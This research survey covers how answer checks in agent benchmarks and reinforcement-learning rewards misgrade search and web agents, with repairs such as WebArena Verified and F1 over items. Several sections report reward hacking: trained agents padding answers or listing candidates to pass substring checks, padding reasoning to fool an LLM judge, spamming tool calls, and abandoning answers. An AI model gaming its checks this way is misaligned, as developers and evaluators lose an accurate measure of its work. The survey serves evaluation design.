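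The audit sampled only failures, so the estimate of wrong passes for web agents is based on the 197 passing runs in AgentRewardBench. Experts rejected 32 of them. Lù and colleagues don't describe any of the 32 in detail, so it's unclear how many passed because of a weak string match and how many because a website check missed an agent's mistake.

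## What agents learn when the check is their reward

When the check supplies the reward, training leads the agent to write more of whatever passes. A weakness in the check that ordinary agents rarely hit can then become the usual way to pass. An error rate from an audit of runs recorded before training can therefore be far too low for the trained agent.

### How a verdict changes the model

To train a search agent this way, a developer needs a set of questions with reference answers. The model makes several attempts at each question. It writes some reasoning and a search query, a program runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. It may search again before it writes a final answer between two markers. The check's score for that answer is the reward. A learning algorithm then adjusts the model so that the text of better-rewarded attempts becomes more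 likely. (It usually skips the search results, because the model didn't write them.)

A common algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm makes every word of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If one attempt in eight passes, its advantage is about 2.6. If seven in eight pass, each passing attempt has an advantage of only about 0.4. The algorithm therefore reinforces an unearned pass especially strongly on a hard question where the honest attempts failed. If all eight attempts earn the same reward, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

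A simplified example shows how fast a rare exploit can spread. Suppose an agent gives a single answer 99% of the time and is right in 40% of those cases. The other 1% of its answers list several candidates, and 90% of these lists pass a substring check. If every list counts as wrong, the check passes 1.5% of wrong answers. Suppose each round of training then scales the share of each kind of answer in proportion to its pass rate. The odds of a list grow by a factor of 90/40, or 2.25, per round. After six rounds, 57% of the answers are lists, and the same matching rule passes 62% of wrong answers. Real training algorithms change these shares by different amounts, but they also shift them toward the answers that pass more often.

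### Substring rewards and long answers

Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) compared three of the string rules as rewards in *R1-Searcher*. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Base, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, on 8,148 questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. The model had already learned to search in a short first stage. Exact match (EM) and the substring check, which the paper calls cover exact match (CEM), each gave a reward of 1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. For token F1, the reward was the F1 score itself, from 0 to 1. Under all three rules, an output in the wrong format lost 2 points.

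The table gives each trained model's scores under all three rules, with one column for each reward. Bamboogle is a set of 125 questions that were not used in training.

| Test set and scoring rule | Trained on EM | Trained on CEM | Trained on F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, EM | 55.0 | 53.4 | 58.0 |
| HotpotQA, CEM | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.4 |
| HotpotQA, F1 | 69.3 | 68.8 | 71.9 |
| 2Wiki, EM | 29.0 | 51.8 | 55.4 |
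| 2Wiki, CEM | 29.0 | 59.2 | 63.6 |
| 2Wiki, F1 | 30.0 | 61.7 | 63.7 |
| Bamboogle, EM | 24.8 | 46.4 | 45.6 |
| Bamboogle, CEM | 28.0 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| Bamboogle, F1 | 33.2 | 59.0 | 57.7 |
| Mean of the three CEM scores | 39.7 | 59.5 | 60.6 |

The F1 reward gave the best results overall, and Song and colleagues recommend it. But its lead over CEM is small, and on Bamboogle the CEM-trained model was ahead by two questions.

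The paper charts the length of whole responses, including the reasoning, not just the answers. F1 training produced the longest responses and EM training the shortest. Song and colleagues also noticed that a model trained on CEM often gave long responses that included extraneous information along with the correct answer. They list this as one reason they tightened their format rules, which now allow only a short final answer between the markers. The scores in the table probably come from training in which the rules already limited this extra information.

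An answer that passes CEM but fails EM contains the reference plus something else, so the share of such answers is a rough measure of surplus words. Averaged over the three datasets, that share was 9.0% for the CEM-trained model, 7.6% for the F1-trained model and 3.4% for the EM-trained model. With the format rules in place, CEM training therefore added only slightly more surplus text than F1 training did, at least to answers that contained the reference.

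Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ZEROSEARCH*, describe a worse case of the same problem but attribute it to exact match. They train search agents on results generated by a language model to avoid the cost of a real search engine. In preliminary runs with what they call an exact-match reward, the model tended to write excessively long answers to improve its chance of including the right one, so they switched to F1.

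A substring reward would make answers longer, but a reward for whole-string equality can't have done so, because adding any word to a matching answer makes it fail. Sun and colleagues define exact match as equality after normalization for their final tests, but they give no formula for the preliminary reward. It most likely tested whether the answer contained the reference, as cover exact match does. The answers may also have grown for an unrelated reason, without the length being rewarded. Either way, the observation is poor evidence against exact match as defined here.

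*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an exact-match (EM) reward led to shorter final answers than an F1 reward. During the first 250 steps of training, the mean length, presumably in words or tokens, was 2.42 under EM and 2.85 under F1, and 90% of answers were no longer than 3 under EM and 4 under F1. This difference would be expected if F1 rewards adding a second candidate answer that is more than half as likely as the first, but fuller names and dates would also lengthen answers.

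Neither Song and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues count how many of the long answers listed competing answers. The best figures on this kind of exploit come from an experiment on tool calls. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions with tools such as compound databases and property calculators. Each question came with a reference sequence of calls. One of their rewards measured only recall, the share of the reference calls that the model made, so it did not penalize unnecessary calls, just as a substring check does not penalize unnecessary words.

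Dariani and colleagues left out the supervised warm-up they normally give the model, so that any bad behavior the reward allowed would show clearly. After 100 training steps, the model made 18.33 calls per question, about half of them repeats, while the reference solutions averaged 3.15. Recall reached 98.25%, but precision fell to 19.70%, and in 97% of runs the model used all its allowed calls without giving an answer. With three other rewards, which used F1 and so penalized extra calls, the average stayed between 3.06 and 3.16 calls, and no run used all its allowed calls.

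### When the agent stops answering

Xu and colleagues found a different failure when F1 was the reward. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, using the PPO algorithm. The models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and received three passages per search. The table gives the models' average scores on seven question-answering datasets, as percentages.

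| Reward in training | 7B model, EM | 7B model, F1 | 3B model, EM | 3B model, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 47.1 | 28.8 | 35.0 |
| EM | 42.2 | 49.6 | 29.7 | 35.2 |
| F1 with penalties | 42.9 | 52.5 | 32.1 | 40.0 |

The models trained on plain F1 scored lower than the EM-trained ones even when tested on F1, so the wording of their answers doesn't fully explain their lower scores. The training record suggests that they scored lower because they had largely stopped answering. When the overall score dropped sharply, the share of questions answered had dropped too, while accuracy on the answered questions stayed fairly steady.

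Xu and colleagues explain that a missing answer and a wrong answer both earn zero, so the model drifts toward the simpler behavior. They added two small penalties:

reward = F1 − 0.1 (if the model never searched) − 0.1 (if it gave no answer)

A wrong answer after a search now earns 0, giving no answer after a search earns −0.1, and giving no answer without a search earns −0.2. Training became stable, and average scores rose above those of the models trained with exact match.

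The explanation is incomplete, because a missing answer also gets zero reward under exact match (EM). The incentive not to answer should be even stronger there, since a partly right answer gets zero too. The paper also reports that, with an older prompt that required explicit reasoning after every new piece of information, the EM-trained model eventually produced refusals such as "I cannot answer". Answer avoidance therefore depends on the prompt as well as the reward.

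The comparison also lacks a model trained on EM with the same two penalties, so we can't tell how much of the final lead comes from F1 and how much from the penalties. The lead over plain EM is modest. With PPO, it is 0.7 points for the larger model and 2.4 for the smaller. Xu and colleagues also trained both models with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, and there the leads are 1.7 points for the larger model and 0.3 for the smaller when the seven datasets are weighted equally. (The paper prints an EM average of 43.7 for the larger model under REINFORCE, but that figure gives equal weight to two groups of datasets. Weighting each dataset equally gives 42.5.) F1 with penalties beat plain EM in all four comparisons, which is some evidence that the combination helps.

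### Why the rankings of EM and F1 disagree

Song and colleagues found that F1 training beat EM training by 21 points on the mean CEM score, while Xu and colleagues found that plain F1 training scored 3 points below EM training on the larger model. Different penalties for not answering could explain much of this discrepancy. Song and colleagues deducted 2 points from any output without a properly marked answer, so their F1 reward already included a far larger version of the penalty that Xu and colleagues added later.

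But F1 training doesn't always collapse without such a penalty. Sun and colleagues used F1 alone and found that the model still consistently produced well-formed responses. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, also trained a working agent on F1, with missing answers scored zero. In a later run with an LLM judge as the reward, they added a small bonus for giving an answer even if it was wrong, which had almost no effect. Penalties for not answering seem to make little difference unless a run is prone to collapse.

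| Study | Model | Training questions | Algorithm | Cost of giving no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B-Base | HotpotQA, 2Wiki | Reinforce++ | 2 |
| Sun and colleagues | Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.2, 3B to 7B | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | Mainly REINFORCE | None |
| Xu and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3B and 7B | Natural Questions, HotpotQA | PPO, REINFORCE | None, or 0.1 with penalties |
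| Wan and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Natural Questions, TriviaQA, 2Wiki | GRPO | None |

The studies differ in so many ways that a gap of a few points between two papers can't be credited to the reward. When Xu and colleagues changed only the prompt, so that it no longer asked for explicit reasoning, the larger EM-trained model's score rose from 40.3% to 42.2%. That 1.9-point gain is larger than the 0.7 points that separated EM from F1 with penalties. All four studies also used models with at most 8 billion parameters, which may respond to a reward differently from the much larger models behind leading agents.

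A comparison within one paper is cleaner but can still change two things at once. Song and colleagues gave a failed answer −1 under EM and CEM but 0 under F1, so the format penalty was larger relative to the answer reward under F1. The difference in scale can't fully explain EM's poor result, because CEM used the same scale as EM and did nearly as well as F1.

Song and colleagues blame EM's strictness, which they consider unsuitable for open-ended questions. Their scores fit this explanation only partly. The EM-trained model did well on HotpotQA, beating the CEM-trained model on two of the three measures. On 2Wiki, which made up half of the training mix by source, it scored 29.0% under both EM and CEM. CEM, the substring check, also accepts right answers with extra words around them, but it accepted none that EM had rejected. The model's other answers were mostly wrong, or right but in words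 that even CEM rejected. A strict reward can cause this by giving the model too little to learn from, but so can a single unlucky run, and the paper gives only one result per reward.

### Right answers that earn nothing

When a check rejects a right answer during training, the model learns to avoid it. How much harm this does depends on whether the errors follow a pattern. With the false-positive rate *a* and the false-negative rate *b*, a right answer earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The difference that training can learn from is then

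(1 − *b*) − *a* = 1 − *a* − *b*

instead of 1. If the errors strike at random, right answers still earn more than wrong ones as long as *a* + *b* is below 1. Training slows down but keeps its direction.

The slowdown can be large on hard questions. Suppose the model is right in 20% of its attempts and makes eight attempts per question. With a perfect check, at least one attempt passes on 83% of questions. If the check rejects half of the right answers, that falls to 57%. On the remaining 43%, every attempt earns zero, so there are no differences in reward for GRPO to train on.

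Errors caused by wording are systematic, so a model can learn to avoid them. Kamalloo and colleagues found that exact match rejected 82% of InstructGPT's correct answers when the prompt contained no examples, mostly because of their form. A model that trains on exact match soon learns to give a bare name or number, so *b* should fall as training proceeds. Errors remain where the reference answers follow no consistent form, for example if some dates put the month first and others the day.

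In *MMSearch-R1*, Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025) had good results with a strict reward on suitable data. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which accepts images, on 5,000 questions about pictures, about 3,400 of which required a search. The accuracy part of the reward was 1 for an exact string match and 0 otherwise, with a deduction if the agent had searched. Format made up a tenth of the total reward. On five test sets, GPT-4o accepted 54.6% of the trained agent's answers and 51.6% of those from the same base model without this training. The untrained model always ran two searches per question, and the trained agent ran about a third fewer.

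So a model trained on exact strings also scored higher with a judge that accepts other wordings. But Wu and colleagues had prepared the data for a rule-based reward. They wanted concise, unambiguous answers, and they discarded every question that an earlier model failed in all eight attempts. Such a filter removes questions that are too hard, but it can also remove questions whose reference answers no model reproduces word for word.

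Without the deduction for searching, the reward was slightly higher, but the agent soon searched at nearly every opportunity. A developer who wants any quality in the agent besides a matching answer usually has to include it in the reward.

Exact matching suits measured quantities less well. Dariani and colleagues tried a reward that weighted the model's choice of tools and its final answer equally. To score the answer, a program checked whether each value returned by the reference tool calls appeared verbatim after normalization. Only 57% of the numeric values matched, although the model reported 92% of them to within 1%. If every value within 1% counts as right, the check rejected 38% of the right values (35 of every 92).

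The run with this mixed reward was the least stable of those that penalized extra calls. Its F1 on call arguments was 82.71, compared with 84.26 for the reward that scored tools and arguments but not the answer. Dariani and colleagues conclude that the answer half of the reward added noise. The experiment doesn't test whether a numerical tolerance would have fixed this, because the mixed reward differed from the others in more than the strictness of its matching.

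### A judge as the reward

Wan and colleagues trained a better agent when they replaced F1 with an LLM judge as the reward. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the live web with a search tool and a page-reading tool, in three runs per reward. The judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, received both the agent's answer and the reference answer. A stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, scored the agents on 1,176 questions from ten benchmarks, including GAIA. The judge-trained agent's learning curve rose well above the F1-trained agent's.

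The paper's headline scores overstate the effect of the reward, and only its curves show that effect separately. The average rose from 61.40% for the F1-trained agent to 71.07% for the best agent, but the best agent also used a different learning algorithm, trained on harder and cleaner questions, and was allowed to recover from malformed tool calls at test time. Allowing recovery added 1.2 points by itself.

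Wan and colleagues give examples of answers to the test questions that F1 scored wrongly. A birth date that was one day off scored 0.67. In training, such a score leaves the agent little reason to check the day, because the right date would add only 0.33. F1 also gave zero to some right answers, such as "Trojans" for "the Trojan side" and "56,000" for "56000".

The last of these is avoidable. The SQuAD script deletes commas, so it would give "56,000" full marks. Wan and colleagues also include punctuation removal in their definition of F1, so their code seems to have handled the comma differently, perhaps by replacing it with a space. If the training reward used the same code, part of the judge's advantage came from a normalization fault that a developer could fix in one line.

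A judge that treats the reference answer as correct will also grade wrongly when the reference is wrong. Wan and colleagues used a language model to screen their training questions for unclear wording and wrong or incomplete references, and removed 62% of the questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and 2Wiki.

The judge-trained agent may also have learned to give answers that judges accept, whether or not they are correct. The training and test judges belong to the same model family and agreed on 97.62% of the test answers. Wan and colleagues examined the 28 disagreements and found that the training judge was wrong in 15, but had passed an incorrect answer in only four of those. Examining disagreements can't reveal errors that both judges made, but two other checks make a large shared error less likely. The researchers inspected 100 of the test judge's verdicts by hand and found strong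 agreement, and an agent trained with GPT-5-Nano, a judge from another company, did about equally well.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Repurposing Synthetic Data for Fine-Grained Search Agent Supervision*, caught an agent gaming a judge. They wanted to give partial credit to attempts that had found most of the facts but ended in a wrong answer. Their training questions came from a program that replaces names with descriptions. One question asks the agent to identify a naval officer from descriptions of a polar expedition, a scientific initiative and a medal. The hidden names are the ship *Tegetthoff*, the International Polar Year and the Founder's Medal of the Royal Geographical Society. A right answer earns a reward of 1, and a wrong one earns up to 0.3, depending on how many of the hidden names appear in the agent's reasoning compared with the best attempt at that question.

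In preliminary tests, a language model judged whether the reasoning mentioned each name. The agent learned to pad its reasoning with verbose, loosely relevant phrases that contained none of the names, and the judge gave it credit. Zhao and colleagues give no figures for the padding. They switched to exact matching of the full names, which takes almost no compute and gives such phrases no credit. With the exact rule, the partial credit raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average on seven question-answering sets from 61.4% to 64.2%. Raising the maximum credit from 0.3 to 0.5 lowered scores on most of the four benchmarks they tried, perhaps because it gave the agent too much incentive to collect names.

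This is good evidence for strict matching where the target is a fixed name. The rule is still a kind of substring check, since a name counts wherever it occurs in the reasoning and other names carry no penalty. It works because the agent must produce specific names that are not in the question. Zhao and colleagues also excluded the search results from the comparison. When they included the results, many failed attempts scored highly for names that the agent had retrieved but never used.

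The same paper shows why a developer might still want a judge for final answers. The trained agent answered the question about the naval officer with the right name, Karl Weyprecht, followed by 50 words that mostly restate the question. Zhao and colleagues count the question as solved. Exact match would fail the answer, and token F1 would give it 0.09. A substring check would pass it, but would also pass an answer that named several officers, including Weyprecht.

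How easily an agent can mislead a judge probably depends on what the judge reads. The judge that Zhao and colleagues abandoned had to search long stretches of reasoning for partial successes, while Wan and colleagues' judge compared a final answer with a short reference. Wan and colleagues report no gaming, but they stopped training after 320 steps, and an exploit that starts out rare takes time to spread.

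## Repaired checks compared with the originals

Researchers can test a repair by comparing the verdicts of the original and repaired checks on the same tasks. If they have the agent's recorded answers, they can run both checks on them and read only the answers on which the checks disagree. A change from fail to pass either removes a false negative or creates a false positive, while a change from pass to fail either removes a false positive or creates a false negative. Someone has to read the answers to tell which happened. A test that tracks only one kind of error, as BenchJack's patching rounds did, can miss new errors of the other kind.

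Comparing the original and repaired checks on the same answers misses every answer that both checks grade incorrectly. It also works less well if the repair rewrites the task, because the old answers were written for a different request. The researchers then have to run the agent again, and an agent that succeeds on 40% of 812 tasks can gain or lose a couple of percentage points between runs by chance.

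### WebArena Verified

ServiceNow researchers applied this kind of repair to WebArena and released the result in December 2025. According to the abstract of *WebArena Verified*, they kept the websites, audited all 812 tasks, clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected misaligned checks. They also replaced substring matching with type-aware comparison and removed the LLM judge.

Agents now return a JSON object, which is text with named fields, instead of a plain string. ServiceNow specifies three main fields: the action (retrieve, navigate or mutate, meaning change something), the status and the results. Later versions call the action field `task_type` and the results field `retrieved_data`. Every task has one check on this response. Tasks that open a page or change something usually also have a check on the recorded network traffic between the browser and the site. The toolkit saves both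 the response and the traffic, so anyone can rescore an old run with a newer version of the check.

The only measured effect in the abstract is a drop of approximately 11% in false negatives for the one baseline agent tested. The size of the improvement depends on what the 11% is a share of. In AgentRewardBench's 310 WebArena runs, for example, the original rules rejected 55 of 119 true successes. On the most literal reading, removing 11% of those 55 errors would correct six runs and raise the agents' combined score by about 2 points. An 11-percentage-point drop in the share of true successes rejected would correct 13 runs. If the 11% is a share of all runs, 34 would be corrected and the combined score would rise by about 11 points. The abstract has no matching figure for false positives, and results from one agent are weak evidence about agents that word their answers differently.

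### One answer under the old and new rules

ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified* shows how the new check handles one answer. The task asks for the monthly count of successful orders in an online shop from January to May 2023. The agent mixes short and full month names, reporting 12 for "Jan", 7 for "Feb", 5 for "March", 9 for "April" and 5 for "May".

Suppose `must_include` graded this answer as plain text and required the strings "January", "12", "February", "7" and so on. The answer doesn't contain "January", so it would fail even though it is correct. A second agent could write the months in full but swap the counts for January and February. Its answer would be wrong but would still pass, because it contains every required string.

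The new check works on the JSON response:

1. It reads the action, status and results from their fields.
2. It converts each value according to its type. "Jan" becomes "january", the number 12 becomes 12.0 and "RETRIEVE" becomes "retrieve".
3. It compares the converted values with the stored ones. Each count must belong to its month, so the swapped answer fails.
4. It gives a score of 1 only if everything matches, and prints the raw and converted values so that a person can see whether the conversion caused an error.

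In this example, the new check corrects both a false negative and a false positive, which an extra normalization step can't do. The JSON format also rules out two wrong answers that the substring check accepted in the Quest Lumaflex example. A list of five products fails because the reference has only one result, and a denial fails because the required format has no field for it. However, an agent that gives the right counts in ordinary prose now fails too. ServiceNow responds that modern language models rarely have trouble producing valid JSON.

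Another of ServiceNow's examples is less convincing. A WebArena task asks for the full address of every US international airport within a 60 km drive of Niagara Falls. ServiceNow quotes a leaderboard agent's long sentence to show that agents interpreted "full address" in different ways. But the agent named only Buffalo-Niagara airport, while the sample answer in the new format lists two airports. If two is correct, the agent's answer was wrong regardless of how it formatted the address.

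### Why the agent has to report its status

Some WebArena tasks only ask the agent to reach a page, and the original check tested where the browser ended up. An agent that hit its step limit while on the right page therefore passed, even if it hadn't recognized the page and would have left it at the next step. The new check also requires the agent to report success, so the agent fails if it reaches the limit before doing so.

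The action field also helps detect when an agent misreads a request to open a page as a request for data, fails to find the data, and still ends up on the right page. ServiceNow describes the reverse error too, where the agent should retrieve data but only opens the page, and lists it as a pass under the original rules. That can only be true of tasks where the original checked the page alone, since an agent that returns no text fails any task that requires text.

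The field can also cause false negatives. In the task "Open my todos page", an agent that opens the page but labels its work as retrieval fails, although the user has what they asked for.

For impossible tasks, the agent must now choose a specific failure code instead of "N/A". ServiceNow's *Handling of Unachievable Tasks* lists five codes and estimates that a guess among *M* codes passes about one time in *M*, so 20% here. An agent that always gives the most common code could do better, depending on how the codes are distributed. An honest agent also gets no credit if it correctly finds that a shop lists no phone number but reports that the action isn't allowed when the reference is "not found". ServiceNow offers the 1/*M* estimate as an intuition and gives no measured pass rates for guessing or honest agents.

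### Better matching or better instructions?

The repaired tasks include instructions on the form of the answer, so some of the 11% may come from these instructions rather than the new comparison. Instructions alone can have a large effect. For example, adding sample answers to the prompt more than doubled InstructGPT's exact-match score.

A single figure for the whole package combines the effects of the matching and the instructions. To separate them, researchers could run an agent on the old and new task texts and mark both sets of answers with both checks. They would first have to convert the old answers to JSON. Comparing the checks on the same answers would isolate the effect of the matching, and comparing the texts under the same check would isolate the effect of the instructions.

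*Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) uses one of the mixed combinations, for a different reason. Its agent, Baya, acts through an interface to the websites instead of the benchmark's browser, so the new check on browser traffic doesn't detect its actions. Baya can create a requested forum post and still fail, a false negative that the original check avoids by looking for the post on the site. The researchers therefore kept the revised task texts but went back to WebArena's original checks for tasks graded by comparing answer text or page content.

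The rewritten tasks don't always test the same ability as the originals either. One task changed from asking for a product's main criticisms to asking for a list of review titles. In the airport task, the "full address" became a name, a state and a zip code. Such changes make the answer easier to check and sometimes easier to find, so a higher score on the new version isn't due only to more accurate measurement.

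Scores on the "hard" subset also need a label identifying the version used, because two versions share that name. *WebArena Verified* describes a 137-task subset that cuts evaluation cost by 83%, but the subset in the software release has 258 tasks.

### Forbidden strings

A smaller repair keeps the substring check and adds a list of strings that the answer must not contain. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo et al., 2024) calls this function `must_exclude`. In the paper's example, the answer "$1.99, $2.50, $10.00" passes because it contains neither of the forbidden strings, "1.50" and "2.00".

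Forbidden strings reduce false positives when the builder can predict the wrong answers. For the question of whether Campsis or Kalmiopsis has smaller flowers, a builder could require the correct name and forbid the other. An agent that repeats the question would then fail, but so would an agent that correctly writes that one plant has smaller flowers than the other. Like the substring check, this rule also ignores word boundaries, so forbidding "2.00" rejects a correct answer that includes "$12.00".

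A `must_exclude` list is weak against someone who knows what is on it. If the answer to a task is "2" and the list forbids "17", a fixed answer containing all the integers from 0 to 999 fails, but it passes again once its author leaves out the numbers that contain 17. No one seems to have published how much `must_exclude` changes either error rate.

### Making extra answers cost something

Scoring a list by precision as well as recall makes each wrong extra item cost something.

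*DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) provides the best data on how much this matters. Most of its 900 research questions require a complete set of answers, such as all US states that meet some condition. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, matches submitted items to the reference set, and the main score is F1 over items, not words. The paper also reports how many responses contain every right item plus at least one wrong one. A substring check that required every reference item would pass these responses, so we can use the paper's figures to work out what such a check would have reported.

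| Agent | Fully correct | All right items plus extras | Score under a recall-only check | Share of flawed answers it would pass (*a*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Research Agent | 66.1% | 10.3% | 76.4% | 30% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 65.2% | 8.1% | 73.3% | 23% |
| GPT-5 | 59.4% | 6.6% | 66.0% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 56.6% | 9.9% | 66.5% | 23% |
| o3 Deep Research | 44.2% | 11.7% | 56.0% | 21% |
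| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.8% | 1.9% | 14.7% | 2% |

The recall-only check would pass 2% of the weakest agent's flawed answers and 30% of the strongest agent's. The strongest agent's share is higher because an agent has to find every right item before extras can be its only mistake. The check would also put Gemini 3 Pro slightly ahead of GPT-5, reversing their order on fully correct answers, though both gaps are within the margin of error. These agents weren't trying to exploit a recall-only check, and extras would probably be more common if they were.

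F1 still gives agents an incentive to add doubtful items. By the rule derived earlier, adding an item raises the expected score if the item's probability of being correct exceeds about half the F1 the agent can expect. At an F1 of 0.82, roughly the Gemini agent's average, the agent gains by including any item that is more than 41% likely to be correct. For questions with a single answer, Gupta and colleagues remove this incentive by counting answers such as "Canberra or Sydney" as failures.

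Two older benchmarks show how precision and recall work on structured answers. In AssistantBench, some tasks ask for pairs, such as daycare centers and their fees. Yoran and colleagues score each pair, then average over the reference pairs for recall and over the submitted pairs for precision. The names have to be identical. If an agent gives the right fee under a slightly different name for the center, it loses credit twice, once for a missing center and once for an invented one. Numbers get partial credit according to

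max(0, 1 − log₁₀(larger / smaller))

so an answer of $80 when the fee is $100 scores 0.90.

The best system in the AssistantBench paper, a web agent that falls back on a language model's memory, scored 25.2% under these rules and 9.9% under exact match. Both scores come from the same answers, so the 15-point gap is due only to the checks, but it combines credit for correct answers worded differently with partial credit for wrong ones. The expert re-marking of AssistantBench runs also showed that adding precision doesn't make the underlying matching reliable.

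*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks whose answers are whole tables. One task is to list every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, in a table of 533 rows and five columns. The grading program matches rows to the reference by a key, here the date, then checks each cell using its column's rule, which can be exact match, a numeric tolerance, date or link matching, or an LLM judge. It reports F1 over rows and over cells, plus a success rate that counts only perfect tables. A response that isn't a valid table scores zero.

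The strict success rate is fragile because one wrongly rejected cell fails the whole table. If the check wrongly rejected one right cell in 1,000, independently, a perfect table with the concert task's 2,665 cells would pass only 7% of the time, while its cell-level F1 would drop by 0.1 points. The best agent setup, several o3 agents working together, had a success rate of 5.1% and a cell-level F1 of 57.3%. Extra entries weren't the main problem on this benchmark, since recall was well below precision.

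Wong and colleagues report that their program agreed with human experts on 97.8% to 98.3% of cells, depending on the judge model. That agreement is high but somewhat inflated, because while building the benchmark they revised any task on which the automatic and human marks for a sample response agreed less than 95%. The figure also combines wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected cells, and the paper doesn't compare the program with a plain string check on the same tables.

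Some extra items in an answer are harmless. *AutoBuddy* (2026), which tests whether office agents can find their own tasks, doesn't mark an agent wrong for listing a request that somebody has already answered, as long as the agent lists it as done. This avoids penalizing useful information, but somebody has to decide in advance which extra items are harmless.

### Judges with instructions on hedging

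An LLM judge can accept "Canberra, I think" and reject "Canberra or Sydney", provided its instructions explain the difference. For the question set SimpleQA, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, had a model grade each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Later prompts for the same questions draw the lines in different places:

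- *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) prints a prompt that permits hedging and guessing if the full reference is there and nothing in the answer is wrong or contradictory.
- *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) lets an answer mention several candidates only if it commits to one. Otherwise the grade is "not attempted".
- The prompt in *Cortex* (2026) marks an answer incorrect if it adds a false claim.

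The last rule would fail "Canberra, founded in 1920" even if the question asked only for Australia's capital, because the city was founded in 1913. That is a false negative if the benchmark is meant to test only the answer, but not if it is meant to test everything the model writes.

*KoSimpleQA* (2025), a Korean version of SimpleQA, reports the only large measured effect. Its judge too often graded wrong answers as "not attempted". Adding three kinds of counter-example to the judge's prompt raised its agreement with human experts on the choice between "not attempted" and "incorrect" from 75.27% to 97.58%, based on a hand check of one model's outputs. This doesn't change the share of correct answers, because neither grade is a pass, but it does affect scores that treat the two grades differently, such as accuracy on attempted questions.

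Other repairs try to make the judge more consistent. The *SimpleQA Verified* team had the existing judge grade each response ten times at a high randomness setting, to find the kinds of answer it graded inconsistently, and then revised the prompt. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) averages three gradings and lets the judge answer "unknown", which its researchers found made the grading more accurate. None of these sources gives separate rates for wrong answers passed and right answers failed before and after the change. Better instructions on hedging don't prevent the mistakes judges made on web runs when they accepted an agent's account of its own work, and they don't stop agents from learning to exploit a judge's weaknesses during training.

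It may be simpler to stop agents from hedging in the first place. When Epoch AI runs *SimpleQA Verified*, it tells models that there is no penalty for being wrong and asks for a single best guess. This makes answers easier to grade, but it turns many honest admissions of ignorance into guesses, some of which will be right by luck.

### Questions written for exact answers

Benchmark designers can write questions that a simple check can mark instead of building a more sophisticated check. Wei and colleagues wrote each SimpleQA question to have one indisputable answer. Even so, OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* estimates an error rate of about 3% in the dataset, which no change to the judge can remove.

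In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark that generates a fictional company, with simulated sales, support and call-recording systems, and uses a program to compute each answer from the company's data. For eight of its question templates, they require that the agent can access the evidence, that the data allows only one answer, that the answer has an exact stated form, and that the obvious answer is wrong.

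One question asks what discount a customer is owed for poor service. The contract record shows 0%, but on a recorded call a salesperson promised five percentage points for each month the customer had to open an urgent support ticket, up to 15. The agent has to find that remark, then count the months in the ticket system. The right answer is 15%, starting in December 2023 and covering ten months. The agent returns these as three JSON fields in stated formats and passes only if all three equal the stored values.

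This design is meant to prevent false positives that no matching rule can catch, in which an agent gets the right string by a shortcut. Reading the obvious record gives the wrong answer, and guessing correctly is hard. One question offers five possible causes for a lost sale, so a guesser would have a 20% chance of picking the right cause, but the answer must also include a ticket number and an exact dollar amount. Stating the answer format should also keep false negatives low.

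Gruenbaum and colleagues don't compare their check with another one, so they haven't measured its effect on either error rate. Their results contain some indirect evidence. The best of the 12 agents, built on Claude Fable 5.1, passed 18 of 24 runs, but on the two hardest questions all the agents together passed only one of 72 runs. Formatting slips probably don't explain this, because ten of the 12 agents had both required values wrong in every run on those questions. A wrong reference answer or an unfair question is harder to rule out. The researchers haven't tested how well people do, and their result files don't keep the agents' answers, so nobody can mark them again.

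### What benchmarks use in 2026

Benchmarks published in 2026 have taken up several of these repairs, often in combination.

| Benchmark | How it decides success | Does a language model grade? |
|---|---|---|
| TimeWarp (Ishmam and Marino) | Exact match, required and forbidden strings, number and list matching; all of a task's checks must pass | Only on subjective tasks |
| DeepSearchQA (Gupta and colleagues) | F1 over items | Yes, to match items |
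| *AutoBuddy*, finding tasks | Precision and recall, with each listed task matched to one real task | No |
| Era (Gruenbaum and colleagues) | Every JSON field equals the stored value | No |

Some studies have also switched to repaired versions of older benchmarks. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) reports results on WebArena Verified instead of WebArena because its researchers consider the audited answers and fixed rules more reliable. *Web2BigTable* (2026) uses WideSearch's column-by-column rules, and *FALCA* (2026), a method for training search agents, reports DeepSearchQA's F1.

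*WebChoreArena* (2025), a set of more tedious tasks on WebArena's sites, kept the original `exact_match`, `must_include` and `fuzzy_match` rules, with GPT-4o as the judge. Other builders avoid checking answer text where they can. *WebPageBench* (2026) has the web page record what the agent does, and compares those events, including intermediate steps, with the task's conditions. That works for filling in a form or changing a setting, but when a user asks a question, the benchmark still needs a way to mark the answer.
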